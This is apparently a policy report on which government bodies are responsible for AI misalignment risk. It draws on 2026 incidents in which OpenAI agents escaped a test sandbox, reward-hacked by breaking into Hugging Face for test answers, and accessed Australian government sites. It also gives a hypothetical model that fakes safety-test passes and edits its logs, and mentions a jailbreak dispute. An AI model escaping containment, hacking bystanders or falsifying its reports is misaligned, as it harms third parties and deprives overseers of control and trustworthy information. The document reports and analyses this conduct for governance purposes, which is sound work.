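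An agency could own a risk like misalignment if a legislature gave it the job. China has taken a step in that direction by listing AI security beside earthquakes and cyberattacks in its national emergency plan of February 2025, according to The Strategist. Stix and colleagues note that a US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy evaluate the likelihood of loss of control.

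The absence of a villain may matter less than the third premise suggests. Mengesha and colleagues also examined scenarios in which AI helps concentrate power, including some in which a person deliberately sets out to seize it. Their pilot found existing institutions about as badly prepared for these scenarios as for loss of control.

A government can assign a risk to an agency by cause, meaning what produces the harm, or by consequence, meaning where the harm falls. A nuclear regulator is an example of assignment by cause. Under assignment by consequence, the health regulator is responsible if patients die because a hospital's equipment failed, whether the reason was a flood, a hacker or a bad batch of batteries.

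The most serious challenge to the idea that misalignment has no owner is assignment by consequence, which makes regulators responsible for harms in their sectors whatever the cause. If an AI agent loses a bank's records, the bank already has a regulator, which does not need to know whether the agent was misaligned, badly tested or working for a thief. The third premise supports this objection, because every sector's regulator has a reason to care about misalignment if it can harm any sector.

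Britain has largely chosen this approach. According to the House of Lords Library, it has no law specific to AI and regulates AI in the context where it is used. Scientific American's *Safeguarding AI Is Up to Everyone* defends a similar position, arguing that AI's uses are too varied for any one federal agency to manage. *Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns*, from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, reviewed 28 common worries about AI and concluded that only four called for regulation aimed specifically at AI. For superintelligence, it recommended only policies that stop short of regulation.

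People who favour assignment by cause have three replies. One is that agencies chosen by consequence act only after someone has been hurt. This is overstated, because bank supervisors spend much of their time trying to prevent failures and could do the same with AI agents. Stix and colleagues recommend limiting loss of control through factors outside the model, namely where people deploy it, what resources it can reach and what permissions it has. A financial regulator could restrict all three in banks without knowing much about how developers train models.

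The second reply is that these agencies cannot see what happens inside developers. Suppose a widely used model learned in training to create extra credentials for itself whenever it lacks access to something, and it does this at a hospital, a bank and a water company in the same week. Each of the three regulators hears about one odd incident at most. Only the developer can notice that all three have the same cause. *Signals in the Noise* similarly describes AI oversight as spread across partly overlapping instruments, with developers knowing more than the officials who oversee them.

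The last reply concerns authority. The two 737 MAX airliners that crashed belonged to airlines in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Those countries' regulators could ground the aircraft, but Boeing's software changes needed the FAA's approval. AI has no clear equivalent of the FAA. The lawyer Tom Whittaker reports in *Preparing for AI Emergencies* that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concluded in September 2025 that British ministers lacked the powers they would need to step in during an AI emergency. If the government as a whole lacks those powers, its sector regulators cannot gain them by cooperating.

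These last two replies are strongest for internal deployment, when a developer uses a model inside the company. A bank regulator can limit what an agent does in a bank, but a model that has not left the laboratory does not yet fall within any regulator's sector. According to Gold, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that a system under test had escaped its lab environment and hacked into another organisation. Any regulator of that organisation could take an interest in the damage, but would have had no authority over the test. The third premise is therefore right about what happens inside developers, but much less convincing about ordinary commercial use, where most harms fall within some agency's remit.

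Assigning responsibility by cause also has a practical weakness, because somebody has to establish the cause. When the small firm's bookings database disappeared, the loss was obvious, but working out whether the cause was misalignment, a criminal's instructions or a mistyped script could take days of reading logs. An agency responsible only for misalignment might spend those days finding out whether it should handle the case.

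### Whether governments neglect misalignment, and why

The best data on the fourth premise comes from *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). The paper examined 684 federal documents about AI that had their last major activity between January 2020 and January 20, 2026, including bills that never passed. A language model had classified each document by which risks it mentioned and whether it described detailed measures against them.

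| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 71 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |

Misalignment gets about a quarter as many mentions as fraud and a third as many as cyberattacks and weapons, so the fourth premise is right about the difference in attention. But the last two rows do not fit the explanation. Unreliable AI has no wrongdoer and no single agency in charge of it, yet it gets more mentions than either kind of misuse. Environmental harm has a large and well-known federal agency, but it gets no more mentions than misalignment.

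Hung and colleagues caution that they counted documents and did not measure how well the government manages each risk. The collection mostly leaves out general laws, such as those on pollution or fraud, that apply to AI without naming it. This may explain the low figure for environmental harm. It also means the table probably understates the difference between misalignment and fraud, since many general laws cover fraud.

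The figure may be low because the risk has no owner, but also because officials doubt the risk. Uuk and colleagues note that loss of control can look less well supported than risks with simpler causes, even when the danger is comparable. Evidence on the most dangerous behaviours may stay limited whether or not the danger is real, because a responsible researcher cannot run a fully realistic test. They advise regulators not to dismiss the risk, but also not to take resources from risks with better evidence, which would make some of the apparent neglect reasonable caution.

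Doubt can also prevent a risk from getting an owner. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those that officials judge less likely than once in 100,000 years. The public register based on it treats AI as a long-running background trend rather than a possible emergency. A department is unlikely to become the lead for an emergency that is not on the government's list.

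Industry pressure is the third candidate. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* describes a fight in 2026 between the Commerce Department, national security officials and aides sympathetic to the industry. Fear of falling behind China gives those aides a strong argument. Speaking about research, an interviewee in Nathan and Hyams said that rules in one country may simply encourage businesses to move to another.

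It is less clear why industry pressure would hold back work on misalignment more than work on misuse. Perhaps it is because a law on misalignment burdens developers, while a law against AI-assisted fraud mainly burdens fraudsters. But the companies' position is mixed. Gold reports that more than 1,300 senior staff at major technology companies signed a letter asking the government for tools to slow AI development, and that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. Both companies had objected earlier in the year when the government restricted their models.

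The White House fight also seems to conflict with Buzbee's theory that agencies wait for others to act on a shared problem, since several agencies were competing for the job. But the job was to test the most powerful models for threats to national security, and the winner could do that thoroughly without ever taking responsibility for misalignment.

### When small incidents become common

Wiener's account of neglect depends on rarity, and milder forms of misalignment are no longer rare. After the PocketOS and Replit deletions and the break-ins of summer 2026, it is easy to imagine an agent doing something its operator did not authorise. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs a political fund promoting AI safety, told Gold that "nobody" in Congress had considered AI regulation an immediate priority six months earlier, and that a growing number of members now found AI safety urgent. Carson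 has an interest in saying so, but the change he describes is what one would expect from Wiener's theory.

Frequent small incidents also allow governments to learn by trial and error, which Wiener thought impossible with the worst catastrophes. How much they can learn depends on whether large failures resemble small ones. Seismologists can estimate how often a region will have a big earthquake from its record of small ones, because the ratio between the two is fairly regular. Nobody has found such a ratio for AI. Agencies may learn little about a model that hides what it is doing from one that deletes a database and apologises. They could become quite good at handling small incidents while still neglecting rare catastrophes.

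The incidents make the rival explanations easier to test. Researchers could repeat the count by Hung and colleagues for documents written after July 2026. The break-ins should have reduced officials' doubts, but Congress has not passed a law giving any agency responsibility for misalignment. If attention to misalignment catches up with attention to misuse without such a law, doubt was probably the main obstacle. If the new documents treat the break-ins purely as hacking, the lack of an owner becomes the better explanation.

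If lobbying by developers were the main reason proposed regulations rarely address misalignment, the topic should come up more often in measures developers have little reason to oppose, such as research grants, crisis exercises and training for officials. If it is just as scarce in those measures, lobbying cannot be the main cause.

AI-assisted bioweapons are another comparison. Like misalignment, they are mostly a fear about the future, but agencies that already deal with biological threats are responsible for them. If they received much more effort than misalignment despite similarly thin evidence, that would favour the ownership explanation. The existing count cannot be used to test this because it groups weapons with cyberattacks, which happen every day.

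A case where responsibility moved for unrelated reasons would be more informative than a comparison of countries with and without an owner, because governments that already worry about a risk are the most likely to create an owner for it. Burnham's reorganisation may be such a case, as it seems to have had little to do with misalignment. If British work on loss of control shrinks under the new arrangements even as the evidence for the risk grows, it would be hard to attribute the decline to doubt about the risk.

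## Who responded when AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026

On several occasions in 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training or testing broke into other organisations' computer systems without being told to. An AI system that acts outside what its operator authorised, without a person directing it, is often called a rogue agent. Two of these cases are documented in enough detail to test the argument that no government agency owns the risk of misalignment, because we can trace who found out and when, and ask what those people had the authority to do.

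### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could carry out cyberattacks. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model more capable than any of its public models. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had reduced the safeguards meant to keep them from hacking. It ran the models in a sandbox, a closed environment that was supposed to have no direct access to the internet.

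The models looked for a way to score highly without doing the task as intended. They exploited security flaws to leave the sandbox around July 9. From July 11 to 13 they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, because they had inferred that it might have the test answers. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, calls this the first publicly confirmed case of AI models breaking into a bystander's systems entirely on their own.

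Hugging Face detected the attack and stopped it. OpenAI first found evidence of the escape on July 18 or 19, nine or ten days after it happened, and announced on July 21 that its models were responsible. The company could presumably have shut down the test at any time, but it did not know it had a reason to. The attack involved about 17,600 logged actions, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later found that roughly 700 agents had taken part.

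Covino and colleagues contrast the attack on Hugging Face, in which no person chose the target, with two earlier cases. In November 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's model Claude for espionage, but people directed the operation, so it was misuse. Anthropic's Mythos had broken out of a sandbox, but a simulated user had told it to, and it did not then attack anyone else.

Poor security was also a failure in this case, because OpenAI gave a hacking task to models with weakened safeguards and put them in an insecure sandbox. This matters for deciding who would handle the case. A security inspector could examine the sandbox, but somebody else would have to find out why the models stole the answers instead of doing the task. The memo mentions media reports that OpenAI had received warnings about that aspect of its training.

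OpenAI and Hugging Face investigated, as did the security company CrowdStrike, METR, and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. They had plenty of expertise, but unlike the National Transportation Safety Board after an air crash, private organisations cannot compel anyone to show them the evidence.

The memo names no federal agency that took charge, and no federal rule required OpenAI to report the attack to one. California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have laws on reporting AI incidents, but Covino and colleagues think the attack probably fell below all three laws' reporting thresholds. Even for incidents above the thresholds, the laws require little more than a summary. The memo recommends clarifying that the White House's voluntary programme for reviewing models applies as soon as a developer starts using a model internally.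 This supports the argument's third premise, that misalignment can arise where no agency is yet looking.

The memo lists questions for Congress to ask, rather than an agency's findings. They include when and how OpenAI notified Hugging Face, what data the models kept, and whether the same versions were still doing other work inside OpenAI. An air accident investigator would ask a manufacturer questions like these almost immediately.

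A duty to report would not have made the news public any sooner. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report, and OpenAI went public within three days of finding the evidence. The lack of a responsible agency mattered more afterwards, when nobody in government could insist on answers or check that the company had fixed the problem.

Hugging Face reported that the safeguards on commercial AI models had hindered its defence during the attack. The attacking models were running with reduced safeguards, while the models available to the defenders had full safeguards. Covino and colleagues propose that the government arrange access to the strongest models for its own agencies and contractors and for operators of critical infrastructure. Hugging Face managed without such help, but it is an AI company with skilled engineers, and it had noticed the attack itself.

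### An email to a public inbox

The Hugging Face attack was the first of these cases to become public, but about three weeks before it, an experimental OpenAI model had got into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

OpenAI had asked the model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figures and took steps the company had not authorised, according to *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), from Bot Mutiny, a news site that follows rogue agents. Most of the dates come from emails and text messages that the government later tabled in parliament. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), in the Australian Computer Society's magazine Information Age, uses these messages to reconstruct events and places the access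 between 4 and 5 a.m. on June 19 in eastern Australia. That was still June 18 in California, which probably explains why other accounts give the earlier date.

OpenAI discovered the access in August, while reviewing billions of past training and test runs because of what had happened at Hugging Face. Its security team had recorded the incident by August 12. The company has said it wanted to finish investigating before giving the affected agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

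It finally sent an email at 2:42 a.m. on September 10 to an address where Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, receives tips from the public about security flaws. Staff checked that inbox once a day and read the email the following afternoon, a Friday. On Monday they began verifying the flaw, and their head of cybersecurity told other technology executives about "a potential vulnerability". On Tuesday, September 15, they confirmed it and notified the Australian Signals Directorate, the intelligence agency that also leads on cybersecurity. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the Australian AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until about September 19, nine days after the email.

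| Period | Days | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 to August 12 | 54 | Apparently nobody |
| August 12 to September 10 | 29 | OpenAI |
| September 10 to September 19 | 9 | Services Australia from September 11, the signals directorate from September 15 |

Staff at Services Australia checked the flaw and fixed it, which is the normal response to a security report. Little more would have been necessary if a student had reported it. But the email came from OpenAI, whose model had used the flaw, so the most important questions were whether the model was still running and what else it had got into. Bot Mutiny, relaying the Guardian, reports that Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on September 22, eleven days after reading the email.

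Besides the incident at Services Australia, OpenAI's agents had retrieved data from the Victorian health department, the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI told the health department on September 10, the crime bureau on September 18 and the institute on September 24. It told each one about its own systems, so only OpenAI could see that the incidents formed a pattern.

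OpenAI also decided which of its agents' activities to disclose. It said that their activity at the Institute of Health and Welfare had not met its disclosure thresholds, which it did not publish, because the data they obtained appeared to be public. The agents had also tried and failed to get past the institute's access controls.

OpenAI's account of the Medicare case also changed. In its September 10 email to Services Australia, the company said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but it later said publicly that the model had retrieved some. The email described a "security vulnerability", whereas on September 28 OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for "a new kind of cyber incident". The company had known about the Hugging Face attack for seven weeks when it sent the email, so it could have told the agency then that this was more than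 a routine flaw.

The Medicare access may not have been a break-in. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, examined old versions of the portal and found that it had let guests run queries without logging in since 2025, so the agent may have done only what the site permitted. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told The Record that it was "still unclear" whether the incident amounted to a hack. But after The Record published its analysis, OpenAI gave a fuller account, saying that the model had run commands on the server. Neither OpenAI nor the government has released the logs.

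An agency whose remit covered hacking by AI agents might therefore have spent September working out whether the case fell within it. A remit covering misalignment would have been easier to apply, whether or not the site had left access open, because OpenAI itself said that the model had acted without authorisation.

### What the Rapid Review found

On September 24, only about five days after the Prime Minister's office learned of the incident, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) announced a review of how the government had prepared for it and responded. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* attributed the incident to "mis-aligned activity during an internet research task, resulting in a cyber incident".

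Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on November 10. The government initially withheld the rest of the report. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese suggested national security was the reason. The full text is now public.

The most important finding in PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* is that officials' incident response procedures work well for malicious cyber activity, which they have planned for and practised, but "are not designed to identify and respond to novel incidents of this kind". Officials were unsure whether the incident was new, or how new, so nobody across government considered its wider implications early on.

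This is good evidence for the second premise, that existing missions are built around wrongdoers and other familiar dangers. Officials escalate a case when it resembles something they have been told to escalate, such as an attack by a foreign intelligence service, and a flaw in a statistics website that had exposed no patient records did not. The finding is narrower than the full argument, though, because Services Australia and the signals directorate both recognised that a flaw in a government website was their business. Nobody dealt with the part of the incident that concerned the behaviour of OpenAI's model.

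The review was also partly a self-assessment. PM&C carried it out with Services Australia, the signals directorate, the cyber coordinator and the AI Safety Institute, and the first two had handled the email. An outside investigator might have pressed harder on why the email took so long to pass between them. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the report showed that Australia's cybersecurity agencies were "among the best in the world". That is compatible with the finding about procedures, because no agency can have failed to follow a procedure if none covered the incident. The company was the most clearly held to account in public, when its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee on October 6.

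The review judged the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. Its third recommendation is that the government consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" that includes "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". Because the recommendation lists misaligned behaviour separately, a developer might have to report a model that deceived its engineers or evaded their controls even if it never accessed anyone else's computer. Such a requirement would reach much further than SB 53's rule on loss of control.

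Such a duty would give an agency the information it needs to own the risk, but ministers have not committed to one. The recommendation they accepted in full asks the government only to "consider" reporting. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendation creates no duty and sets no start date. It also does not specify who would receive the reports, so the next developer could comply by writing to another public inbox.

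Somebody would also have to decide how serious misaligned behaviour must be before it has to be reported. Models ignore instructions in small ways all the time, and OpenAI's search through its records covered billions of runs. Officials would get too many reports to handle if developers reported every case. But if developers set the threshold themselves, the government would be in the same position as it was with the Institute of Health and Welfare.

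The fourth recommendation, which deals with part of this problem, is that the government look at ways to encourage timely reports of incidents and near misses, perhaps by protecting companies that come forward. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the model would be Australia's "Limited Use" rules, which restrict what the government can do with information that a company volunteers about a cyber incident. Similarly, pilots in the United States can report their own mistakes to NASA in confidence, and the FAA usually waives the penalty if the mistake was accidental. Such a scheme would collect near misses like the agents' failed attempts to get past the access controls at the Institute of Health and Welfare.

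This kind of protection could conflict with the eighth recommendation, which asks officials to consider criminal penalties, including for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from doing harm. A developer that expects prosecution has a reason to say as little as possible. The review argues that collaboration and accountability have to work together, and they can if the law punishes concealing an incident more heavily than the incident itself.

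Two other recommendations show how little direct authority Australia had. One is for closer exchanges with leading developers, including staff secondments. The other is to encourage those companies to do research and safety work in Australia, to "maximise leverage" over them. Like Indonesia and Ethiopia after the 737 MAX crashes, Australia could protect itself but could not fix the product. The United States also had no AI equivalent of the FAA for Australia to call.

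The review predicts that AI will change the likelihood and severity of many kinds of emergency. The existing crisis framework already divides emergencies by type, and the review calls for the lead agency for each type to revise its plans. It does not propose a single owner for misalignment, so responsibility would depend on the kind of emergency that results. Albanese went further on the day he accepted the recommendations, announcing a dedicated AI safety regulator that the government plans to create through legislation in 2027.

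### Websites of the US government

The US and Canadian governments were also affected. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, found that groups of agents it linked to OpenAI had probed the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and two American websites in May and June, before either of the better-known incidents. OpenAI told The Record that much of this activity overlapped with cases it was already reviewing. Bot Mutiny also reports Transluce's finding that agents made rudimentary attempts to hack the websites of the US Education Department and Library and Archives Canada. Officials in both countries said they had seen no sign of a successful break-in.

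News reports sometimes put it more strongly. The Queenslander's *PM boosts calls for global AI response after US hack* (September 26, 2026) described US government sites as hacked and said that Albanese was using the news to press for global standards. An unsuccessful attempt is much less serious than a break-in, but it is equally good evidence of what the agents were inclined to do.

No government agency appears to have been the first to notice any of these cases. Hugging Face caught the attack on its own systems, OpenAI found the Medicare access in its own records, and a nonprofit traced the American probes. The companies' reassurances also rest on their own searches. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that by early October, OpenAI had notified a sixth Australian government site, and Anthropic had told the parliamentary committee that a review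 of its transcripts found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems. Anthropic may well be right, but no Australian agency had the means to check.

### How much difference an owner would have made

News of the Medicare access took 92 days to reach the Prime Minister's office, but the Australian government was responsible for only nine of them. The email sat unread for a day and a half. Staff then checked the flaw until September 15, with a weekend in between, as they would have checked any other. The lack of an owner best explains the last four days, when the signals directorate knew and the AI Safety Institute did not.

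Even those four days may reflect known weaknesses in how Services Australia handled cyber incidents, which might have made it slow to tell others about an ordinary criminal too. CyberMaterial's *Australia's Cybersecurity Agencies Reform* (2024) reported that in 2024 the Australian National Audit Office had found the agency's arrangements for handling such incidents only "partly effective". The agency agreed to ten recommendations from the audit office.

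OpenAI accounts for the other 83 days. A 15-day deadline like California's, running from August 12, would have brought the email forward by two weeks, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before the company noticed. That would take a rule requiring developers to monitor their agents during training and testing, and an agency able to enforce it. OpenAI is an American company, so the obvious place for such an agency is the United States. A US agency responsible for this risk could have saved the Australian government far more time than an Australian one, provided it passed on what it learned.

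No one has found any harm caused by the delay. Albanese called the direct implications minor and said that no personal details had been taken, although his assessment relies largely on OpenAI's own account. The agent had finished its research task in June. Officials might have raised the alarm much sooner if the agent had still been active or had damaged something people depend on, such as a hospital's power supply, because ministers pay attention to that kind of damage whatever its cause. These cases cannot show how a government would handle either situation. They also involve one company's models, mostly during training and tests, so they provide little evidence about agents that businesses have bought and put to work.

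Small incidents are still worth catching early. The FAA collects reports of minor defects so that somebody can act on them before the next flight. The Medicare access happened about 20 days before OpenAI's models escaped their sandbox and then reached Hugging Face's systems. If OpenAI had noticed the access that week, it would have had time to reconsider how it confined and monitored its agents, though it might not have changed anything before the escape.

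## Police, weapons control and consumer protection as existing missions

If a person had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 as OpenAI's agents did, the police would have known what to do. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a US Senate hearing in September that anyone could replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts of the attack. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying the result would read like "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

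Prosecutors cannot make that substitution in court, and the argument that no agency owns misalignment depends partly on this. Its second premise is that existing agencies look for wrongdoers, for dangerous items and hostile powers, or for injured customers. In 2026 American officials used, or talked about using, all of these missions against AI companies, which provides some evidence of how far each one can be extended.

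The break-ins are a fairly easy case, because the agents got into other people's computers. A case that involves no outsider is harder. Suppose a developer uses a new model inside the company to check the safety of its other models. The model has learned in training that people approve of good test results, so it starts to report passes on tests it never ran and edits its logs to match. When an engineer eventually notices, the model has not been released and has not yet injured anybody.

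### Criminal law looks for someone who meant it

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Its central offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised.

In the Hugging Face attack, it is hard to say whose state of mind that would be. OpenAI's staff decided to run the test, but the models chose the target, and the company learned of the attack only after it was over. The models had identified whose systems they were attacking, but a program cannot be a defendant. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today".

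Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, describes how criminal liability becomes harder to establish as an agent acts more on its own. If a user tells an agent to hack someone, the agent is only a tool and the user is guilty. If the user gives a vague instruction to an agent he knows is good at hacking, a court may ask whether he could have foreseen the break-in. If the agent does something that neither its developer nor its operator anticipated, criminal intent is much harder to prove. The law therefore deals well with misuse but gets weaker as a case looks more like misalignment.

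Some lawyers think prosecutors have more scope to prosecute than this. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) points out that one clause of the Act covers people who cause damage recklessly. OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards, set them hacking tasks and left a link to the outside world, which a prosecutor could well call reckless. But the clause applies only to someone who *intentionally* accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage as a result, so the prosecutor still has to find a person who intended the break-in.

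Their best precedent has the same limit. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself from one computer to another and disabled far more of them than he expected. An appeals court upheld his conviction, even though the program had spread without further direction from him. But Morris had written it to get into computers he had no permission to use, and nobody at OpenAI asked for anything like that.

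Another approach is to point to earlier incidents. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI, told Johnson that only the first company to have such an incident could say it didn't know its models might do this. Anthropic disclosed in late July that its models had got into three organisations' systems during tests, so by August at least two companies knew from experience that this could happen. A company can know that agents sometimes break into systems without knowing that a particular test will lead to a particular break-in, though a jury might give that difference little weight.

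If knowledge can make a company guilty, as Kajunju argues, then a company that searches its records for misbehaving agents is collecting evidence against itself. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts can treat people who deliberately avoid finding something out as if they knew it, but a company that merely neglects to look may escape this.

Civil courts have been more willing to hold companies responsible for what their agents do. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose browser shopped on Amazon for its users, and won a preliminary injunction, which is on hold during an appeal. Alston & Bird note that the court looked at Perplexity's conduct after Amazon withdrew permission and did not ask whether a human had directed each visit. California has also passed a law that generally stops defendants from avoiding civil liability just because an AI system acted autonomously. But Perplexity's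 browser was doing what its users and maker wanted, so the case has limited relevance to misalignment.

Police powers against computer crime and fraud do not help with a model that fakes its safety tests. The model runs on its developer's own computers with permission, and although it has deceived an engineer, no person has committed fraud. If the engineer reported this, the police would have no offence or suspect to investigate, and the closest thing to a victim would be the developer.

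### The Senate hearing and two proposals to change the law

Ohm spoke on September 30, 2026, at a hearing of a Senate subcommittee whose usual business includes disaster management. Its chairman, the Republican Josh Hawley, wanted to talk about liability. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), he argued that an agent is a product and that people who make a product recklessly should be held responsible for the damage it does.

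Ohm largely agreed that the law needed improvement. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports Ohm's view that AI agents were "exposing gaps in the legal frameworks" that protect people from cyberattacks. Ohm suggested amending the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act so that victims of an agent's cyberattack could sue its developer. For serious injuries and deaths, he recommended strict liability, under which a company pays whether or not it was at fault. That would remove the problem of intent, but it would apply only after someone had been harmed.

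The witnesses who discussed misalignment itself asked for quite different things. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 partly in protest and now runs the AI Futures Project, said that the ability to prevent misalignment "seems to be on track to decrease rather than increase". He wanted developers to give outsiders their incident logs and figures on how much computing power they devote to alignment and control. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, warned that capable misaligned agents could learn to hide their goals and become "competent schemers". He asked Congress to require embedded evaluations, in which independent researchers test models during development with the same access as employees. According to Roll Call, he also wanted these evaluations to cover internal use.

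Hobbhahn's researchers would have a fair chance of catching the model that fakes its tests. The bill announced that week was about liability, which would matter only later, if the model went on to harm someone.

Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, called their bill the AI Agent Accountability Act. Graham (2026) writes in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they had introduced it, while LaCasse writes that they had announced plans to. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes its main provisions. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to make operators criminally and civilly liable if they know that their agent will recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of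 it. The US attorney general and the states' attorneys general could prosecute both operators and developers.

The words "should have known" matter most, because a prosecutor would no longer need to prove that anyone at the company intended a break-in, and a developer would gain nothing by not looking at its own records. If the Act had been in force in July, OpenAI would have found it hard to deny knowing that its models could hack, since it was measuring how well they did it. But the offence is still hacking, so the new law, like the old one, would not cover a model that lies to its developer without entering anyone else's system.

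Australia is considering the broader offence that its Rapid Review suggested, for companies that fail to prevent their models from causing harm. EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* reports that Anthony Albanese also mentioned grievous breaches of AI safety standards. No such change is in force, and the government plans more consultation before drafting legislation.

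Australia has a "failure to prevent" offence for foreign bribery. Since 2024 a company has been guilty if someone working for it bribes a foreign official for its benefit, unless the company shows that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. Prosecutors do not have to prove that any manager knew about the bribe. This design suits AI agents in one respect, because liability depends on the company's precautions and not its intentions. But the offence still requires a human to commit a crime. An AI agent cannot commit one, so whoever drafts an equivalent offence for AI agents will have to define the harmful behaviour without referring to anyone's intent.

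Albanese's phrase about safety standards is the only part of either proposal that might cover the model that fakes its tests. If a standard required developers to check a model's reports against independent records, a company that ignored it could be guilty before anyone was harmed. But someone would have to write that standard and inspect companies for compliance, which police forces don't do.

### Weapons control looks for items and recipients

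Governments limit the spread of weapons by listing dangerous items and deciding who may have them. Some are weapons, and others, such as certain chemicals and machine tools, also have peaceful uses. An official deciding whether to license an export considers what the item is, where it is going, who will use it, and for what purpose. In the United States, the Commerce Department runs the system for most items with both civilian and military uses, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

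On June 12, 2026, the department applied this system to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls this the first time a government enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

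The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) dates the first relaxation to June 26. Tech Policy Press quotes the letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that the department lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30 after reviewing its national security concerns.

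As far as anyone outside the government can tell, misalignment played no part in the dispute, which was about a jailbreak, a way for a user to get round a model's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated one that could make a cyberweapon work. Anthropic replied that the technique had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Both accounts concern misuse. Some doubt remains, since Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* points out that the government published neither the order nor its reasons.

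The terms of the order also fit this explanation. It would have let Anthropic's American employees keep using both models inside the company, although a misaligned model is no safer with an American user than with a Canadian one, and misalignment may first appear during internal deployment. Rozenshtein adds that restricting foreign employees could keep away some of the researchers needed to fix whatever worried the government.

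Export control law was poorly suited even to preventing misuse. The department probably relied on a letter telling a company that it needs a licence. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation, and the department had often used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China. But Fable's customers use the model remotely, while the model itself stays on Anthropic's servers, and export controls have not traditionally covered that kind of use. Harvard Law Review calls the export regulations a "strained fit". Gizmodo quotes an analyst, Phillips-Robins, who said that export laws "are not a roving license to ban unsafe products".

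Export officials would have very little authority over the faked safety tests, because the model has stayed in the building and the people it deceived are its makers. They might have more if the model copied itself to a server abroad, but in 2025 the Trump administration rescinded the rule that had put the most advanced models' weights, the numbers that make up a model, on the control list. But the June episode shows how quickly a government can get a model withdrawn when it has a power it thinks it can use. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, and both models were offline within hours.

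### Consumer protection looks for broken promises and injured customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) comes closer to covering misalignment than police or export officials do, mainly because it does not have to prove intent. It can act against deceptive or unfair business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh.

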